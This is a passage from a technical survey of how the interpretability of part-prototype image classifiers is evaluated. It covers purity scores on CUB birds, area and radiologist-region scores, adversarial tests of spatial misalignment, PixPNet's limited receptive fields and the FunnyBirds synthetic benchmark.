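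There is a good reason to ignore the weaker matches, though, because a ProtoPNet similarity map always has a highest point, even when the bird has turned its beak away. If the beak is hidden in 7 of 30 images, no prototype can have a beak share above 23/30, or 0.77, so even a perfect beak detector fails the consistency test unless a neighbouring keypoint has a high enough share. Such images usually have low similarities and so don't reach the top ten. Ignoring weak matches suits PIP-Net especially well. Each of its prototypes has a presence score between 0 and 1, and the network ignores scores below 0.1 when it classifies an image, so its users never see those matches.

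Nauta and colleagues fixed the number of images at ten to avoid choosing a similarity threshold for each network. But some rare prototypes have fewer than ten good matches in CUB, so the paper's picture rows for them also include weaker matches. If the ten images used to compute purity include the same weaker matches, a prototype with six good matches, all of them beaks, could score as low as 0.6.

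Purity also doesn't measure whether a prototype finds a part wherever it occurs. Nauta and Seifert point to a complementary measure from work on time series, inverse purity, which is high when all the examples of a concept fall into one cluster. In a bird dataset, inverse purity would be low if a prototype detected only a few of the red beaks, or if several near-identical prototypes split the red beaks between them, even though each copy could have a purity of 1.0. Nauta and Seifert cite a count of more than 200 identical or visually similar prototypes in ProtoPNet.

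### Results for PIP-Net and earlier networks

Nauta and colleagues measured purity on CUB for PIP-Net and four earlier networks, including ProtoPShare, a version of ProtoPNet that prunes similar prototypes.

| Network | Backbone | Prototypes in use | Purity, training images | Purity, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | ResNet | 202 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet | 202 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
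| ProtoPShare | ResNet | 400 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet | 2,000 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| PIP-Net | ResNet | 731 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt | 495 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

A purity of 0.46 means that a prototype's most common part appears, on average, in 4.6 of its ten best patches. Purity is nearly the same on training and test images, so the prototypes do not seem to depend on memorised photographs.

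Random patches provide a baseline for purity. If all 12 parts are visible, their keypoints are independent, and the bird fills half of the cropped image, ten patches placed at random in the image would have an average purity of about 0.11. This is above zero because the score uses the best of the 12 parts, and at least one of them usually appears in a patch by chance. Ten patches placed at random on the bird would average about 0.16. ProtoTree's 0.14 is between these figures, so its best matches are no more consistent than chance would produce. The other networks score clearly above chance.

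PIP-Net's lead has several possible causes. One is a training step designed to produce the property that purity measures. In this step, which uses no part labels, the network receives two copies of a picture altered to differ in colour or contrast, and the loss is lower when it assigns the same prototype to the same patch in both. With the ConvNeXt backbone, this step alone, before any training on species, produced prototypes with a purity of 0.60 on test images, higher than that of any earlier network in the table.

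The backbone affected the scores more than the design did. On test images, PIP-Net scored 0.28 higher with ConvNeXt than with ResNet, and 0.19 higher than ProtoPNet when both used ResNet. Comparing PIP-Net with ConvNeXt (0.93) to ProtoPNet with ResNet (0.46) therefore mixes the effects of design and backbone. Nauta and colleagues suggest that ConvNeXt's first layer, which cuts the image into patches, helps the network learn parts, and that ResNet's last layers locate features poorly.

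PIP-Net also uses a finer grid of 26 by 26 or 28 by 28 overlapping patches. In a 7 by 7 grid, the patches are fixed tiles, and a keypoint just across a boundary counts as a miss.

Among the earlier networks, purity tends to rise with the number of prototypes. Nauta and colleagues connect this with the example of the sun and the dog, since each prototype has to cover more when a network has few of them. That is plausible, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because ProtoTree and ProtoPool have the same number of prototypes and very different purities.

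Nauta and colleagues also measured purity without the top-ten limit. They trained PIP-Net on PartImageNet, a set of 158 ImageNet classes with outlined object parts, and included every patch with a presence score above 0.5. Average purity was 92%. This partly addresses the objection about hidden weak matches, but the test is easier in another way, since a patch only has to overlap a part's outline rather than contain its central point.

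### Prototypes shared by related species

A prototype that stands for a trait of several related species needs a stricter test. In *What Do You See in Common?*, Manogaran, Maruf and colleagues (2024) present HComP-Net, a network that follows the evolutionary tree of 190 CUB species and learns prototypes at each branching point. These prototypes are meant to mark traits that all the species below that point share, such as a long tail. The recurring failure is that a prototype is over-specific. For the cat family, a network might learn one prototype for the lion's mane and another for the bobcat's spotted back. Together they identify the family, but lions and bobcats share neither trait.

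Manogaran and colleagues take the ten best images from each species below the branching point and calculate the share of patches that contain each part. For each part, they keep the lowest share among the species, and the prototype's purity is the highest of these values:

purity = maxₖ min_d ( n_{k,d} / 10 )

Here d runs over the species. If the eye appears in five of ten patches for one species and seven of ten for another, the eye's value is 0.5.

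HComP-Net also filters out over-specific prototypes without using part labels. It multiplies together a prototype's best score for each species and learns to remove prototypes whose product is low. For example, best scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 give a product of only 0.04, because one species lacks the trait. The filter removed 16.5% of the prototypes, which had a mean purity of 0.29, compared with 0.77 for those it kept. HPnet, an earlier hierarchical network, had a mean purity of 0.14.

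The gap between 0.29 and 0.77 is good evidence that the filter finds the prototypes it should, since the filter doesn't use the part labels. It does not show that the removed prototypes were muddled. A mane prototype could have a share of 1.0 for lions and 0 for bobcats, which gives a purity of 0 even though a person would recognise the mane. The minimum share also tends to fall as the number of species grows, so HComP-Net's 0.77 isn't comparable with PIP-Net's 0.93.

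Manogaran and colleagues tested whether HPnet's coarse 7 by 7 grid caused its low score. A 28 by 28 grid did not raise the score. This suggests that a finer grid alone does not produce pure prototypes, but the evidence is weak because HPnet scores near chance.

### Counting combinations of parts

Ordinary purity rewards the one part that appears most often and ignores everything else in the patch. Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, proposed a variant for FunnyBirds, whose images come with an exact outline of every part. Their pattern purity is:

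PP = 1/k

where k is the number of different combinations of parts among the ten best patches. Suppose six patches show only a wing and four show a wing and a leg. The wing is in all ten, so ordinary purity is 1.0. There are two combinations, so pattern purity is 0.5. Michalski and colleagues show a real prototype of this kind, which matches a red wing with a leg in some patches and only a leg in others.

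Pattern purity detects mixtures that ordinary purity misses, but it doesn't account for how many patches show each combination of parts. One stray patch among ten lowers it to 0.5, the same score as an even split. A slight change of pose can bring the edge of a leg into a wing patch, so some of the penalty will be for harmless variation. Michalski and colleagues therefore call a prototype inconsistent only if at least two combinations each appear in at least two patches.

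The score was used to check a method for repairing prototypes. The method splits an inconsistent prototype by copying it and training the two copies to respond to different groups of patches. On FunnyBirds, pattern purity rose most over the first few splits, and accuracy fell as the number of splits grew.

### Scores based on area

Keypoints mark only the centres of parts, but CUB's object masks allow a comparison of areas. If R is the marked region and O is the object, two simple scores are:

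share of the object covered = |R ∩ O| / |O|

share of the region on background = 1 − |R ∩ O| / |R|

Here |R| is the number of pixels in R, and R ∩ O is the overlap between R and O. Suppose a bird fills 25,000 pixels and the marked region has 2,500, of which 2,000 are on the bird. The region covers 8% of the bird, and 20% of the region is background.

Only the background share has a clear interpretation. Coverage depends heavily on size, since a region of 2,500 pixels can cover at most 10% of this bird. A prototype whose region spread over the whole body would have higher coverage than one that precisely marked the beak. For networks said to recognise parts, high coverage may be a bad sign.

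Schlinge and colleagues include a measure of this overlap, called the content heatmap, in their collection of metrics. They credit it to Chong Wang and colleagues' 2023 work, along with the outside-inside relevance ratio, which uses the similarity values themselves and so needs no cut-off at the top 5% of pixels:

outside-inside ratio = mean similarity outside the object / mean similarity inside the object

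If the mean similarity is 0.3 outside the bird and 0.9 inside, the ratio of outside to inside is 0.33, and lower is better. Schlinge and colleagues replace the ratio with the mean inside minus the mean outside, which is 0.6 in this example. This difference avoids division by a number near zero but, unlike the ratio, depends on the scale of the similarities. ProtoPNet's similarities can reach 9.2 when ε is 0.0001, while PIP-Net's stay between 0 and 1. Unless the maps are rescaled first, the difference will favour the network with larger similarities.

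Area scores also depend on whether R means the highlighted pixels or the rectangle around them. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the rectangles of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree as often too broad, and misleading compared with the heatmap. If the top 5% of pixels form two 35-by-35 squares, one on the head and one on the tail, with centres 100 pixels apart both horizontally and vertically, the squares contain 2,450 pixels but the rectangle around them contains 18,225. All the highlighted pixels could lie on the bird while much of the rectangle shows sky.

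*ProtoSolo* (Peng, He and Chen, 2025) introduces a network that decides each class from a single prototype, and its results show how much the definition matters. The paper tests whether the prototypes can do without the projection step and reports the percentage whose "precision" exceeds a series of thresholds. At the 50% threshold, 61% of the prototypes passed with projection and 70% without it.

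Peng and colleagues describe precision in two ways, as the share of the box that lies on the bird and as the share of the bird that the box covers. Under the first description, 39% of the projected prototypes have boxes that are at least half background. This result isn't far above chance, because a box placed at random on an image that is half bird would be half background on average. Under the second description, most boxes cover more than half of the bird, which is too much for any single part. Broad regions are expected, since ProtoSolo compares whole feature maps instead of single cells. Under either description, the figures don't establish that ProtoSolo's prototypes represent parts.

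### Regions that radiologists marked

In medicine, an expert can mark the area that matters for a diagnosis, which is a more demanding standard than the outline of an object. *IAIA-BL* (2021) describes a part-prototype network that classifies masses in mammograms and introduces a score called activation precision. If E is the region the radiologist marked, the score is the share of the network's highlighted region that lies inside it:

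activation precision = |R ∩ E| / |R|

IAIA-BL's precision was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 0.96) for outlines of the whole lesion and 0.41 (0.39 to 0.43) for the finer markings within it. ProtoPNet and an ordinary VGG-16 classifier had lower precision. Both used information from entirely outside the region containing the lesion, and the researchers concluded that neither should be used in practice.

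Precision falls from 0.93 to 0.41 partly because the finer target is harder to hit, but size may also play a role. If the highlighted region R is larger than the marking E, precision cannot exceed |E|/|R|. A 2,500-pixel region scores at most 0.4 against a 1,000-pixel marking, even if it covers the whole marking. Precision also doesn't penalize regions that are too small, so a network that highlighted only one corner of a lesion would score 1.0.

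The comparison with ProtoPNet also needs care. *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021), a shorter paper on the same network, explains that the developers trained IAIA-BL with a loss based on the radiologists' markings. They used only a small number of finely annotated images for this. IAIA-BL's score is evidence that the loss worked and that a few expert markings can keep a network's attention on the lesion. It is weaker evidence about which architecture would produce better prototypes without those markings.

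Networks without this supervision do much worse. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) evaluates three of them on CBIS-DDSM, a public collection of mammograms, and measures the share of prototypes that respond to an annotated abnormality. ProtoPNet scored 0.36, BRAIxProtoPNet++ 0.30 and PIP-Net 0.28, so roughly two thirds of the prototypes or more did not respond to any annotated abnormality. ProtoPNet's lead is unreliable, because its standard deviation was 0.23. PIP-Net did poorly here despite having the highest purity on birds. Evidently, self-supervised training can produce prototypes that each keep to one bird part and still fail to produce prototypes that keep to the regions a radiologist considers relevant.

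### Touching a part without representing it

Every score in this section relies on the assumption that a prototype represents an annotated part if its region touches that part. This can be wrong, because the region may touch a part the prototype doesn't represent or miss one it does.

A prototype may respond to bright blue, which Nauta and colleagues give as an example of something people understand that is not a part. If its ten best matches come from birds that are blue all over, the patches will land on backs, wings and bellies, and purity will be low. If they come from birds with a blue crown and a brown body, every patch will contain the crown's keypoint and purity will be 1.0, even though the prototype is the same. A reader going by that score would wrongly call it a crown prototype, when it would ignore a red crown of the same shape.

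Real features without a keypoint cause a similar problem. CUB has one point for each wing and none for the pale wing bars that distinguish many warblers. A patch of 32 pixels placed on a wing bar may miss the wing's point, so the prototype scores zero for a feature that a birdwatcher would look for. In a mammogram, a prototype outside the marked region has zero overlap whether it matches an imaging fault or a real sign, such as dense tissue, that nobody outlined.

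A prototype with low purity is not necessarily meaningless. High purity is better evidence that a prototype is meaningful, since random patches almost never reach it, but it doesn't show whether the prototype responds to the part's shape, colour or texture. Nauta and Seifert mention an existing method that measures how much a prototype's match depends on hue, shape, texture, contrast and saturation. These measurements could accompany the purity score.

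Michalski and colleagues compared purity directly with human judgement. They searched automatically for the ten PIP-Net prototypes on CUB whose best patches formed the most dissimilar groups. These ten had an average purity of 0.84, yet the 18 participants judged 91.7% of the prototypes they saw to be inconsistent. After the researchers split the prototypes, purity rose to 0.90, and participants rated 88.3% of the results as more consistent.

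The sample is small, and the search deliberately picked the worst cases. Asking people whether a prototype is inconsistent may also encourage them to find fault. Even so, for most of these prototypes, eight or nine of the ten best patches showed the same part, and people still saw two different things in them. Michalski and colleagues give an example of an inconsistent prototype that combines throat and head regions of different colours, a mixture that a keypoint cannot fully describe.

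Nauta and Seifert recommend intruder detection, a test that needs no part labels. Participants see several patches that match one prototype and one that does not, and pick out the odd one. A prototype for bright blue would pass even if the patches came from different parts of the bird. When Ghorbani and colleagues ran this test on concepts learned by another method, 97% to 99% of the answers were correct. Nauta and Seifert suspect such a test is too easy, and suggest using weaker matches or an intruder that slightly resembles the prototype.

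## Testing locality by changing pixels outside the marked region

Part labels cannot show whether a match came from the pixels inside the marked region, so some researchers test locality by altering the pixels outside the region and measuring whether the match changes. Others build networks in which pixels outside a known patch cannot affect the match.

### How much of the image one cell depends on

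The receptive field of a cell is the set of pixels that can affect its value. In the first layer of VGG16, a common backbone, each cell combines 3 by 3 pixels. The second layer combines 3 by 3 of those cells, so its receptive field is 5 by 5 pixels. Each pooling step halves the grid's width and height, which doubles the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells, so every later layer widens the field by twice as much. In the final 7 by 7 grid, the receptive field is 212 by 212 pixels. The central cell's field covers 90% of a 224 by 224 image. The fields of cells near the edge extend beyond the image, so the average coverage over all 49 cells is 52.5%.

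Carmichael and colleagues put the average receptive field at about 70% of the image for VGG19 and 100% for most of the backbones in earlier papers, so the small box that ProtoPNet draws can be misleading. The enlarged map can also mislead, because it turns 49 numbers into 50,176 pixel values, which makes it look as if the network had scored each pixel separately.

The box may even be in the wrong place. ProtoPNet keeps only the highest similarity in each map, so if a layer swapped the rows and columns of the final grid, the class scores would stay the same, but a box in the upper right would move to the lower left.

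However, a receptive field only shows which pixels could matter. Training may leave distant pixels with almost no influence, so their influence has to be measured.

### The spatial misalignment benchmark

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) define spatial misalignment as the largest possible change in a prototype's similarity map from altering only the pixels outside its marked region. They can't try every alteration, so they search for one that causes a large change.

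For each CUB test image, they choose the prototype with the highest similarity and draw the smallest rectangle around the top 10% of pixels in its enlarged map. This rectangle is usually larger than ProtoPNet's, which makes the test a little more lenient. They then run projected gradient descent on the pixels outside the rectangle to lower the prototype's similarity. Huang and colleagues' adversarial stability score uses the same attack. The attack takes 40 steps of up to 0.01 each, so no value changes by more than 0.4. If the inputs have a standard deviation of 1, that limit is 40% of the typical variation between pixels.

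Four measures compare the original image x with the altered image x′:

location change (PLC) = 1 − average of |b(x) ∩ b(x′)| / |b(x) ∪ b(x′)|

activation change (PAC) = average of (g(x) − g(x′)) / g(x)

rank change (PRC) = average of r(x′) − r(x)

accuracy change (AC) = accuracy on the original images − accuracy on the altered images

Here b is the rectangle, g is the prototype's highest similarity in the image, and r is the number of prototypes from other species with a higher similarity than the chosen one. Because the chosen prototype starts with the highest similarity, the rank change is the number of prototypes from other species that score above it after the pixels change. Lower scores are better for all four measures.

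Suppose the head prototype of the clay-coloured sparrow from the first section has an 80 by 80 pixel box and a similarity of 3.93, and the attack lowers the similarity to 1.40 and shifts the box sideways by 20 pixels. The two boxes share 4,800 of the 8,000 pixels they cover, so the location change is 1 − 0.6, or 40%. The activation change is (3.93 − 1.40)/3.93, or 64%. If the head prototype of Brewer's sparrow still scores 1.47, it now ranks above the chosen prototype, so the rank change is 1. The network would still choose the right species if the wing prototype kept its similarity of 3.04, because the total of 4.44 is well above 1.47. Accuracy would not change, although most of the evidence from the head would be gone.

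### Results for four networks

Sacha and colleagues trained each network three times on CUB with a ResNet34 backbone and averaged the results. All figures except rank change are percentages.

| Network | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
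| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 | 70.4 |

ProtoPNet's strongest match lost almost a quarter of its similarity although no pixel inside the box had changed, and on average 13.5 prototypes of other species overtook it. The average location change of 24% is equivalent to moving an 80 by 80 pixel box sideways by about 11 pixels, but it could also result from many boxes staying still and a few moving across the image.

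The networks rank differently on each measure. ProtoPool's boxes moved most, while ProtoTree lost the most accuracy, 12.1 percentage points. (ProtoTree's starting accuracy is far above the 68.7% to 73.2% in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, so the two groups probably trained it differently.)

TesNet had the smallest activation change. When Sacha and colleagues removed the two losses that distinguish its training, its scores stayed about the same, so they suggest that its similarity function explains the small change. That function projects each cell's vector onto the prototype, whereas ProtoPNet's takes the logarithm of a ratio of distances.

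This could make TesNet more robust, or it could just change the scale of the scores. Suppose the attack raises the squared distance between a cell and a prototype from 0.02 to 0.05. ProtoPNet's similarity falls from 3.93 to 3.04, an activation change of 23%. If the vectors have length 1, a projection falls from 0.990 to 0.975, a change of only 1.5%, although the cell has moved equally far. Activation change is therefore a poor way to compare networks with different similarity functions. Location and rank change depend less on the scale, and TesNet also did best on those, so some of its advantage is probably real.

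Accuracy change has a separate problem, because the attack alters most of the image, including the regions that belong to other prototypes. An attack on a head prototype also changes pixels on the wing, so a perfectly local wing prototype could lose its match. This may be why TesNet lost 5.8 points of accuracy when its prototype activation changed by only 3.4%.

### Training networks to ignore the surroundings

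Sacha and colleagues also propose a remedy, which they call misalignment compensation. It has two parts. The first is an extra loss. During training, they run an image through the network, pick a random prototype of the correct species and black out everything outside the top 10% of its similarity map. They then run the blacked-out image through the network and penalise the difference between the two maps:

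alignment loss = ‖s − s′‖₂

where s and s′ are the prototype's similarity maps for the full and blacked-out images. The second part is masking augmentation. Half of the training images receive one to six random rectangles of grey, random noise or added noise, which teaches the network to cope with missing areas.

They trained ten variants of each network with different weights for the loss, with and without masking, and reported the best one. They appear to have chosen it by the scores in the table, so the reported improvements may be slightly too large.

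| Network | Best variant | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Loss and masking | 8.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 76.5 | 74.0 |
| TesNet | Masking only | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 82.6 | 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | Loss and masking | 30.0 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 81.2 | 77.4 |
| ProtoTree | Loss and masking | 20.7 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 82.9 | 78.0 |

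ProtoPNet improved most. Its activation change fell from 23.7% to 1.7%, and its accuracy on ordinary images stayed the same. ProtoPool barely changed. Sacha and colleagues link this to its similarity function, which subtracts the map's average from its highest value.

Masking alone produced much of the improvement on birds. It cut ProtoPNet's activation change to 5.0% and raised its ordinary accuracy from 76.4% to 78.6%. The loss alone, at its highest weight, cut the activation change to 2.9%, but accuracy under attack was 66.5%, lower than in the original network. On Stanford Cars, masking alone had almost no effect on ProtoPNet's activation change, which was 28.3% with masking and 28.4% without. Masking and the loss together reduced it to 1.3%. Using both is therefore probably best for new data, although the loss adds about 40% to the training time.

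Changing the backbone to VGG16 also helped. ProtoPNet's activation change was then 7.0% and its rank change was 1.2, before any compensation. Sacha and colleagues attribute this to VGG16's narrower receptive field. However, accuracy was 71.0% instead of 76.4%.

### PixPNet and limited receptive fields

Carmichael and colleagues rely on the architecture instead of extra training. Their model, PixPNet, cuts a standard backbone off at an earlier layer, before the receptive fields cover the whole image. To choose where to cut, they tested many backbones on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, and kept those with the best accuracy for a given receptive field size. In the most restricted version, a VGG11 cut after its fourth pooling step, each cell depends on a patch of at most 70 by 70 pixels. This patch is larger than the box of roughly 50 by 50 pixels that ProtoPNet might draw, but no pixel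 outside the patch can affect the cell.

PixPNet traces each cell of the similarity map back to the exact rectangle of pixels it depends on and gives all of those pixels the cell's similarity, instead of enlarging the map. Where rectangles overlap, each pixel keeps the highest value.

To check the heatmaps, Carmichael and colleagues used an existing method, the relevance ordering test. It starts from an image of random noise and restores the original pixels one at a time, beginning with those the heatmap marks as most important. The fewer pixels it takes to recover the prototype's original similarity, the better the heatmap. The table gives the percentage of pixels needed with PixPNet's map and with ProtoPNet's enlargement, for the same trained networks on CUB.

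| Backbone and cut | Average receptive field | Accuracy | Pixels needed, PixPNet's map | Pixels needed, enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, fourth pooling | 8.3 | 72.9 | 11.2 | 30.5 |
| VGG13, fourth pooling | 9.7 | 75.3 | 13.0 | 84.1 |
| VGG16, fourth pooling | 15.7 | 76.4 | 7.0 | 35.5 |
| VGG19, fourth pooling | 22.8 | 77.1 | 21.4 | 99.9 |
| VGG13, fifth pooling | 33.5 | 78.1 | 29.5 | 99.2 |
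| VGG16, fifth pooling | 52.5 | 79.8 | 32.0 | 55.5 |
| VGG19, fifth pooling | 70.4 | 80.1 | 43.4 | 92.9 |

PixPNet's map needed fewer pixels in every case. In the VGG13 cut after its fourth pooling step, the enlargement needed 84.1% of the image to recover a similarity that depends on only about a tenth of it, so it must have ranked many irrelevant pixels above relevant ones. On a ResNet18, Prototypical Relevance Propagation, which traces the score back through the layers, needed 25.4% of the image, compared with 96.8% for the enlargement and 4.1% for PixPNet's map.

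Accuracy rises steadily with the receptive field. A version with a ResNeXt backbone and an average receptive field of 100% reached 81.8%, which is 8.9 points higher than the most restricted version. Some of that gap comes from depth, because cutting a backbone early removes layers as well as narrowing the field. The comparison with older networks is slightly unfair to PixPNet. Carmichael and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's code uses test accuracy to guide training, while they tuned PixPNet on separate validation images.

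PixPNet's explanations are also shorter than ProtoPNet's. PixPNet scores a species by adding up the similarities of that species' ten prototypes, without weights. ProtoPNet's score for one species uses 2,000 similarities and 2,000 weights, although many of the weights are close to zero.

PixPNet's heatmap shows less detail inside the patch because every pixel in a cell's rectangle gets the same value. A user can see that the match came from somewhere in a 70 by 70 square, but not whether it came from the beak or the eye. Stability was also lower in the restricted networks, at 48.3 for the smallest receptive field and 64.7 for the largest.

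Carmichael and colleagues describe PixPNet as the only network of its kind that truly localises to object parts. That description fits the versions with small receptive fields, but in the version with an average receptive field of 52.5%, which had the best consistency score, the central cell depends on 90% of the image. The regions marked by this version accurately show which pixels it uses, but they are far too large to pick out a part.

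### Results published in 2026

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) applied Sacha and colleagues' benchmark to newer networks. ProtoQuant leaves a pretrained backbone unchanged and learns a codebook, a fixed list of vectors that serve as prototypes for all classes. InfoDisent also leaves its backbone unchanged, and ProtoViT adapts prototypes to vision transformers.

| Network | Backbone | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
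|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 11.72 | 6.80 | 0.34 | 87.92 | 86.19 |
| ProtoQuant | DeiT-Small | 20.30 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 85.21 | 84.86 |
| ProtoViT | Vision transformer | 21.68 | 2.92 | 1.28 | 85.40 | 82.80 |
| InfoDisent | Vision transformer | 0.37 | 0.11 | 13.66 | 83.66 | 67.21 |

ProtoQuant kept nearly all of its accuracy, and few other prototypes overtook its strongest one. Janusz and colleagues say that it reduced activation change by several orders of magnitude, but they compare it with results for the four older networks without compensation. TesNet with masking had already reached an activation change of 0.1%, with a smaller location change than either version of ProtoQuant. In the ProtoQuant paper's table, ProtoTree's figures are the same as ProtoPNet's in every column except location change, so Sacha and colleagues are a better source for ProtoTree's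 results.

The ProtoQuant result on DeiT-Small is odd because the similarity hardly changed but the box moved about as much as in older networks. Janusz and colleagues attribute this to the way current methods draw the region. Another possible cause is that ProtoQuant converts similarities into scores between 0 and 1 with a softmax, which flattens out near 1. With two competing prototypes, reducing the gap between their softmax inputs from 7 to 5 lowers the higher score only from 0.999 to 0.993. A match could therefore weaken considerably while its score barely changes, and if several cells score close to 1, a tiny disturbance could change which one is highest.

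InfoDisent had by far the smallest location change, but its accuracy fell by 16.45 points. Its strongest prototype stayed in place and kept its similarity, while about 14 prototypes of other classes overtook it. Judged only by location and activation change, InfoDisent would have ranked among the best.

### Worst-case changes and random noise

The attack finds a change that is close to the worst possible, while real photographs vary in less targeted ways. Schlinge and colleagues use a milder test that adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 outside the box. They measure the location and similarity changes under other names, and add measures that separate movement in the feature grid from movement in the heatmap. If the heatmap moves but the grid stays the same, the fault is in the method that draws the heatmap.

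A rough calculation shows how much stronger the attack is than random changes of the same size. Suppose the similarity responds equally strongly to each of n input values outside the box, rising with some and falling with others. The attack changes every value in the harmful direction, so the effects add up in proportion to n. Random changes mostly cancel out, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of n. Outside an 80 by 80 box, there are 43,776 pixels with three colour values each, so n is 131,328 and the attack has about 360 times the effect. Real networks are neither linear nor this uniform, but the gap is large enough that a network could easily pass the random test and fail the adversarial one.

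In the adversarial test, one successful attack refutes the strict claim that only the marked region matters. A failed attack supports the claim less strongly, because a better search might succeed. The random test checks the more practical question of whether ordinary disturbances change the explanation. Neither test shows whether the explanation would change if the same bird were in front of a different tree, which is probably closer to what a birdwatcher wants to know.

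Ordinary image classifiers are also easy to fool with small targeted changes, so a high activation change may partly reflect this general weakness. Running the same attack inside the box would be a useful control. If it lowered the similarity no more than the attack outside did, the box would be weak evidence of where the match came from.

Altered images may also be unlike anything in the training set. An attacked photograph can look normal and still contain patterns that no camera would produce, and the relevance ordering test starts from pure noise. This matters less for tests of locality than for tests of a part's importance, because a score that depends only on the pixels in the box stays the same however strange the rest of the image becomes. For tests of importance, the FunnyBirds benchmark addresses the problem by rendering birds without the part. Unfamiliar images do make it harder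 to say how often pixels outside the box would change the score in practice, and they give an advantage to networks trained with masked images, which have already been exposed to large disturbances.

A prototype can also be local without being meaningful to a person. In the most restricted PixPNet, a prototype could respond to a patch of blurred background or to a brightness level common in one species' photographs. Its score would depend on nothing outside the patch, but a person looking at the patch could not tell what the network had matched. Conversely, a prototype that reliably finds heads might use the shoulders below to do so, as a person might, and it would do badly in Sacha and colleagues' test even though its label was right.

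## How the FunnyBirds benchmark works

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built the *FunnyBirds* benchmark from computer-generated birds so that they could remove parts one at a time, without the problems of masking them in photographs.

### Fifty species from 26 parts

Each scene starts with a neutral bird body, to which the program attaches a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail. Hesse and colleagues modelled four beaks, three eyes, four feet, nine tails and six wings by hand. The variants of each part differ in shape, colour or both, and the 26 variants allow 4 × 3 × 4 × 9 × 6 = 2,592 different birds. The researchers chose 50 of these at random as the species. The program then varies the viewpoint and lighting and adds random objects to the background.

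The parts in FunnyBirds were chosen by two rules. Each part had to be as specific as possible while still having its own everyday word, and it had to be attached directly to the body, so that removing one part never leaves another disconnected. The body is never removed.

The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, or about ten test images per species. A human expert classified 97.4% of the test images correctly, so the task can be done by eye. The images look like cartoons. Hesse and colleagues tried adding textured parts and real photographs as backgrounds, but the networks learned to ignore these additions and the measurements hardly changed, so the researchers kept the simpler version.

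### Training on birds with missing parts

Hesse and colleagues removed between zero and five randomly chosen parts from each image in half of the training set, so that the altered test images resemble images the network has trained on. If a network had trained only on complete birds and its output fell for a bird without a beak, nobody could tell whether the cause was the missing beak or the unfamiliar kind of image.

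Because the remaining parts of these incomplete birds may fit several species, the training treats every species that has all of those parts as equally correct. If only the tail is left, typically about six of the 50 species fit, and the network should give each of them about a sixth of the probability. If only the body is left, all 50 fit. The researchers also confirmed that a network can't classify these body-only images better than chance, so the background contains no clues about the species.

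Earlier tests dealt with the unfamiliarity of altered images in other ways. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) discusses one called ROAR, which retrains the network on images with the supposedly important pixels deleted. Every explanation method then needs its own retrained network, so the comparison between methods is no longer fair. The deleted area can also reveal the class, since a beak-shaped hole still shows the shape of the beak. FunnyBirds avoids both problems by using one network for all the explanation methods that apply to it and by rendering whatever was behind the missing part.

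In the 2024 paper, Hesse and colleagues also blanked out one random patch in half of the ImageNet training images and continued training a standard ResNet-50 on them. The results give an idea of how much familiarity with blank patches matters. Accuracy on images with the most damaging patch blanked out rose from 41.9% to 54.0%, while accuracy on intact images rose from 76.1% to 76.9%. Part of the original drop in accuracy was probably a reaction to the blank patch itself, but the extra training may also have taught the network to use more of the image.

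The same side effect is likely in FunnyBirds. Training a network on many birds without tails encourages it to use the beaks and wings too, so it may rely on more parts than a network trained only on complete birds.

### Two kinds of ground truth

Hesse and colleagues say their benchmark estimates "ground-truth" importance, a phrase that can mean two things. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that determine the correct label from the features that change a particular model's output. FunnyBirds uses both kinds of ground truth.

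The designer of the dataset can tell from the list of 50 species exactly which sets of parts are enough to identify each one. A species usually has more than one such set, because most of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts are unused. In a random draw of 50 species, the wings and tail alone identify a species about 41% of the time, and three other parts might also be enough. DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, states in its catalogue of evaluation methods that synthetic data can test an explanation's fidelity when the data encode exactly one rationale. FunnyBirds doesn't quite meet that condition, so it accepts any sufficient set.

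The second kind has to be estimated for each network by deleting parts:

importance of part p = f(x) − f(x without p)

Here f(x) is the logit of the bird's species, the raw score the network gives that species before softmax. Even a poor classifier produces this score. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the method to silhouettes, tables and time series, and calculated importances for a time-series classifier with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses) of only 0.63.

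The main weakness of this estimate is that it treats each part as if it acted separately. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a simplified model that processes the parts one by one, and that the real network generally doesn't work that way. They argue that the network itself is the exact explanation, so anything a person can read has to simplify, and that most current explanations assign one importance to each part anyway. In 2024 they added that there is no single answer to how simple the approximation should be.

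The assumption fails when one part can substitute for another. For example, a network might give a species a logit of 12 if it detects either the right wings or the right tail, and 2 if it detects neither. Removing only the wings or only the tail leaves the logit at 12, so both parts get an importance of zero, although removing them together would lower the logit by 10. An explanation that highlighted the wings and tail would be right, but the benchmark would mark it as wrong.

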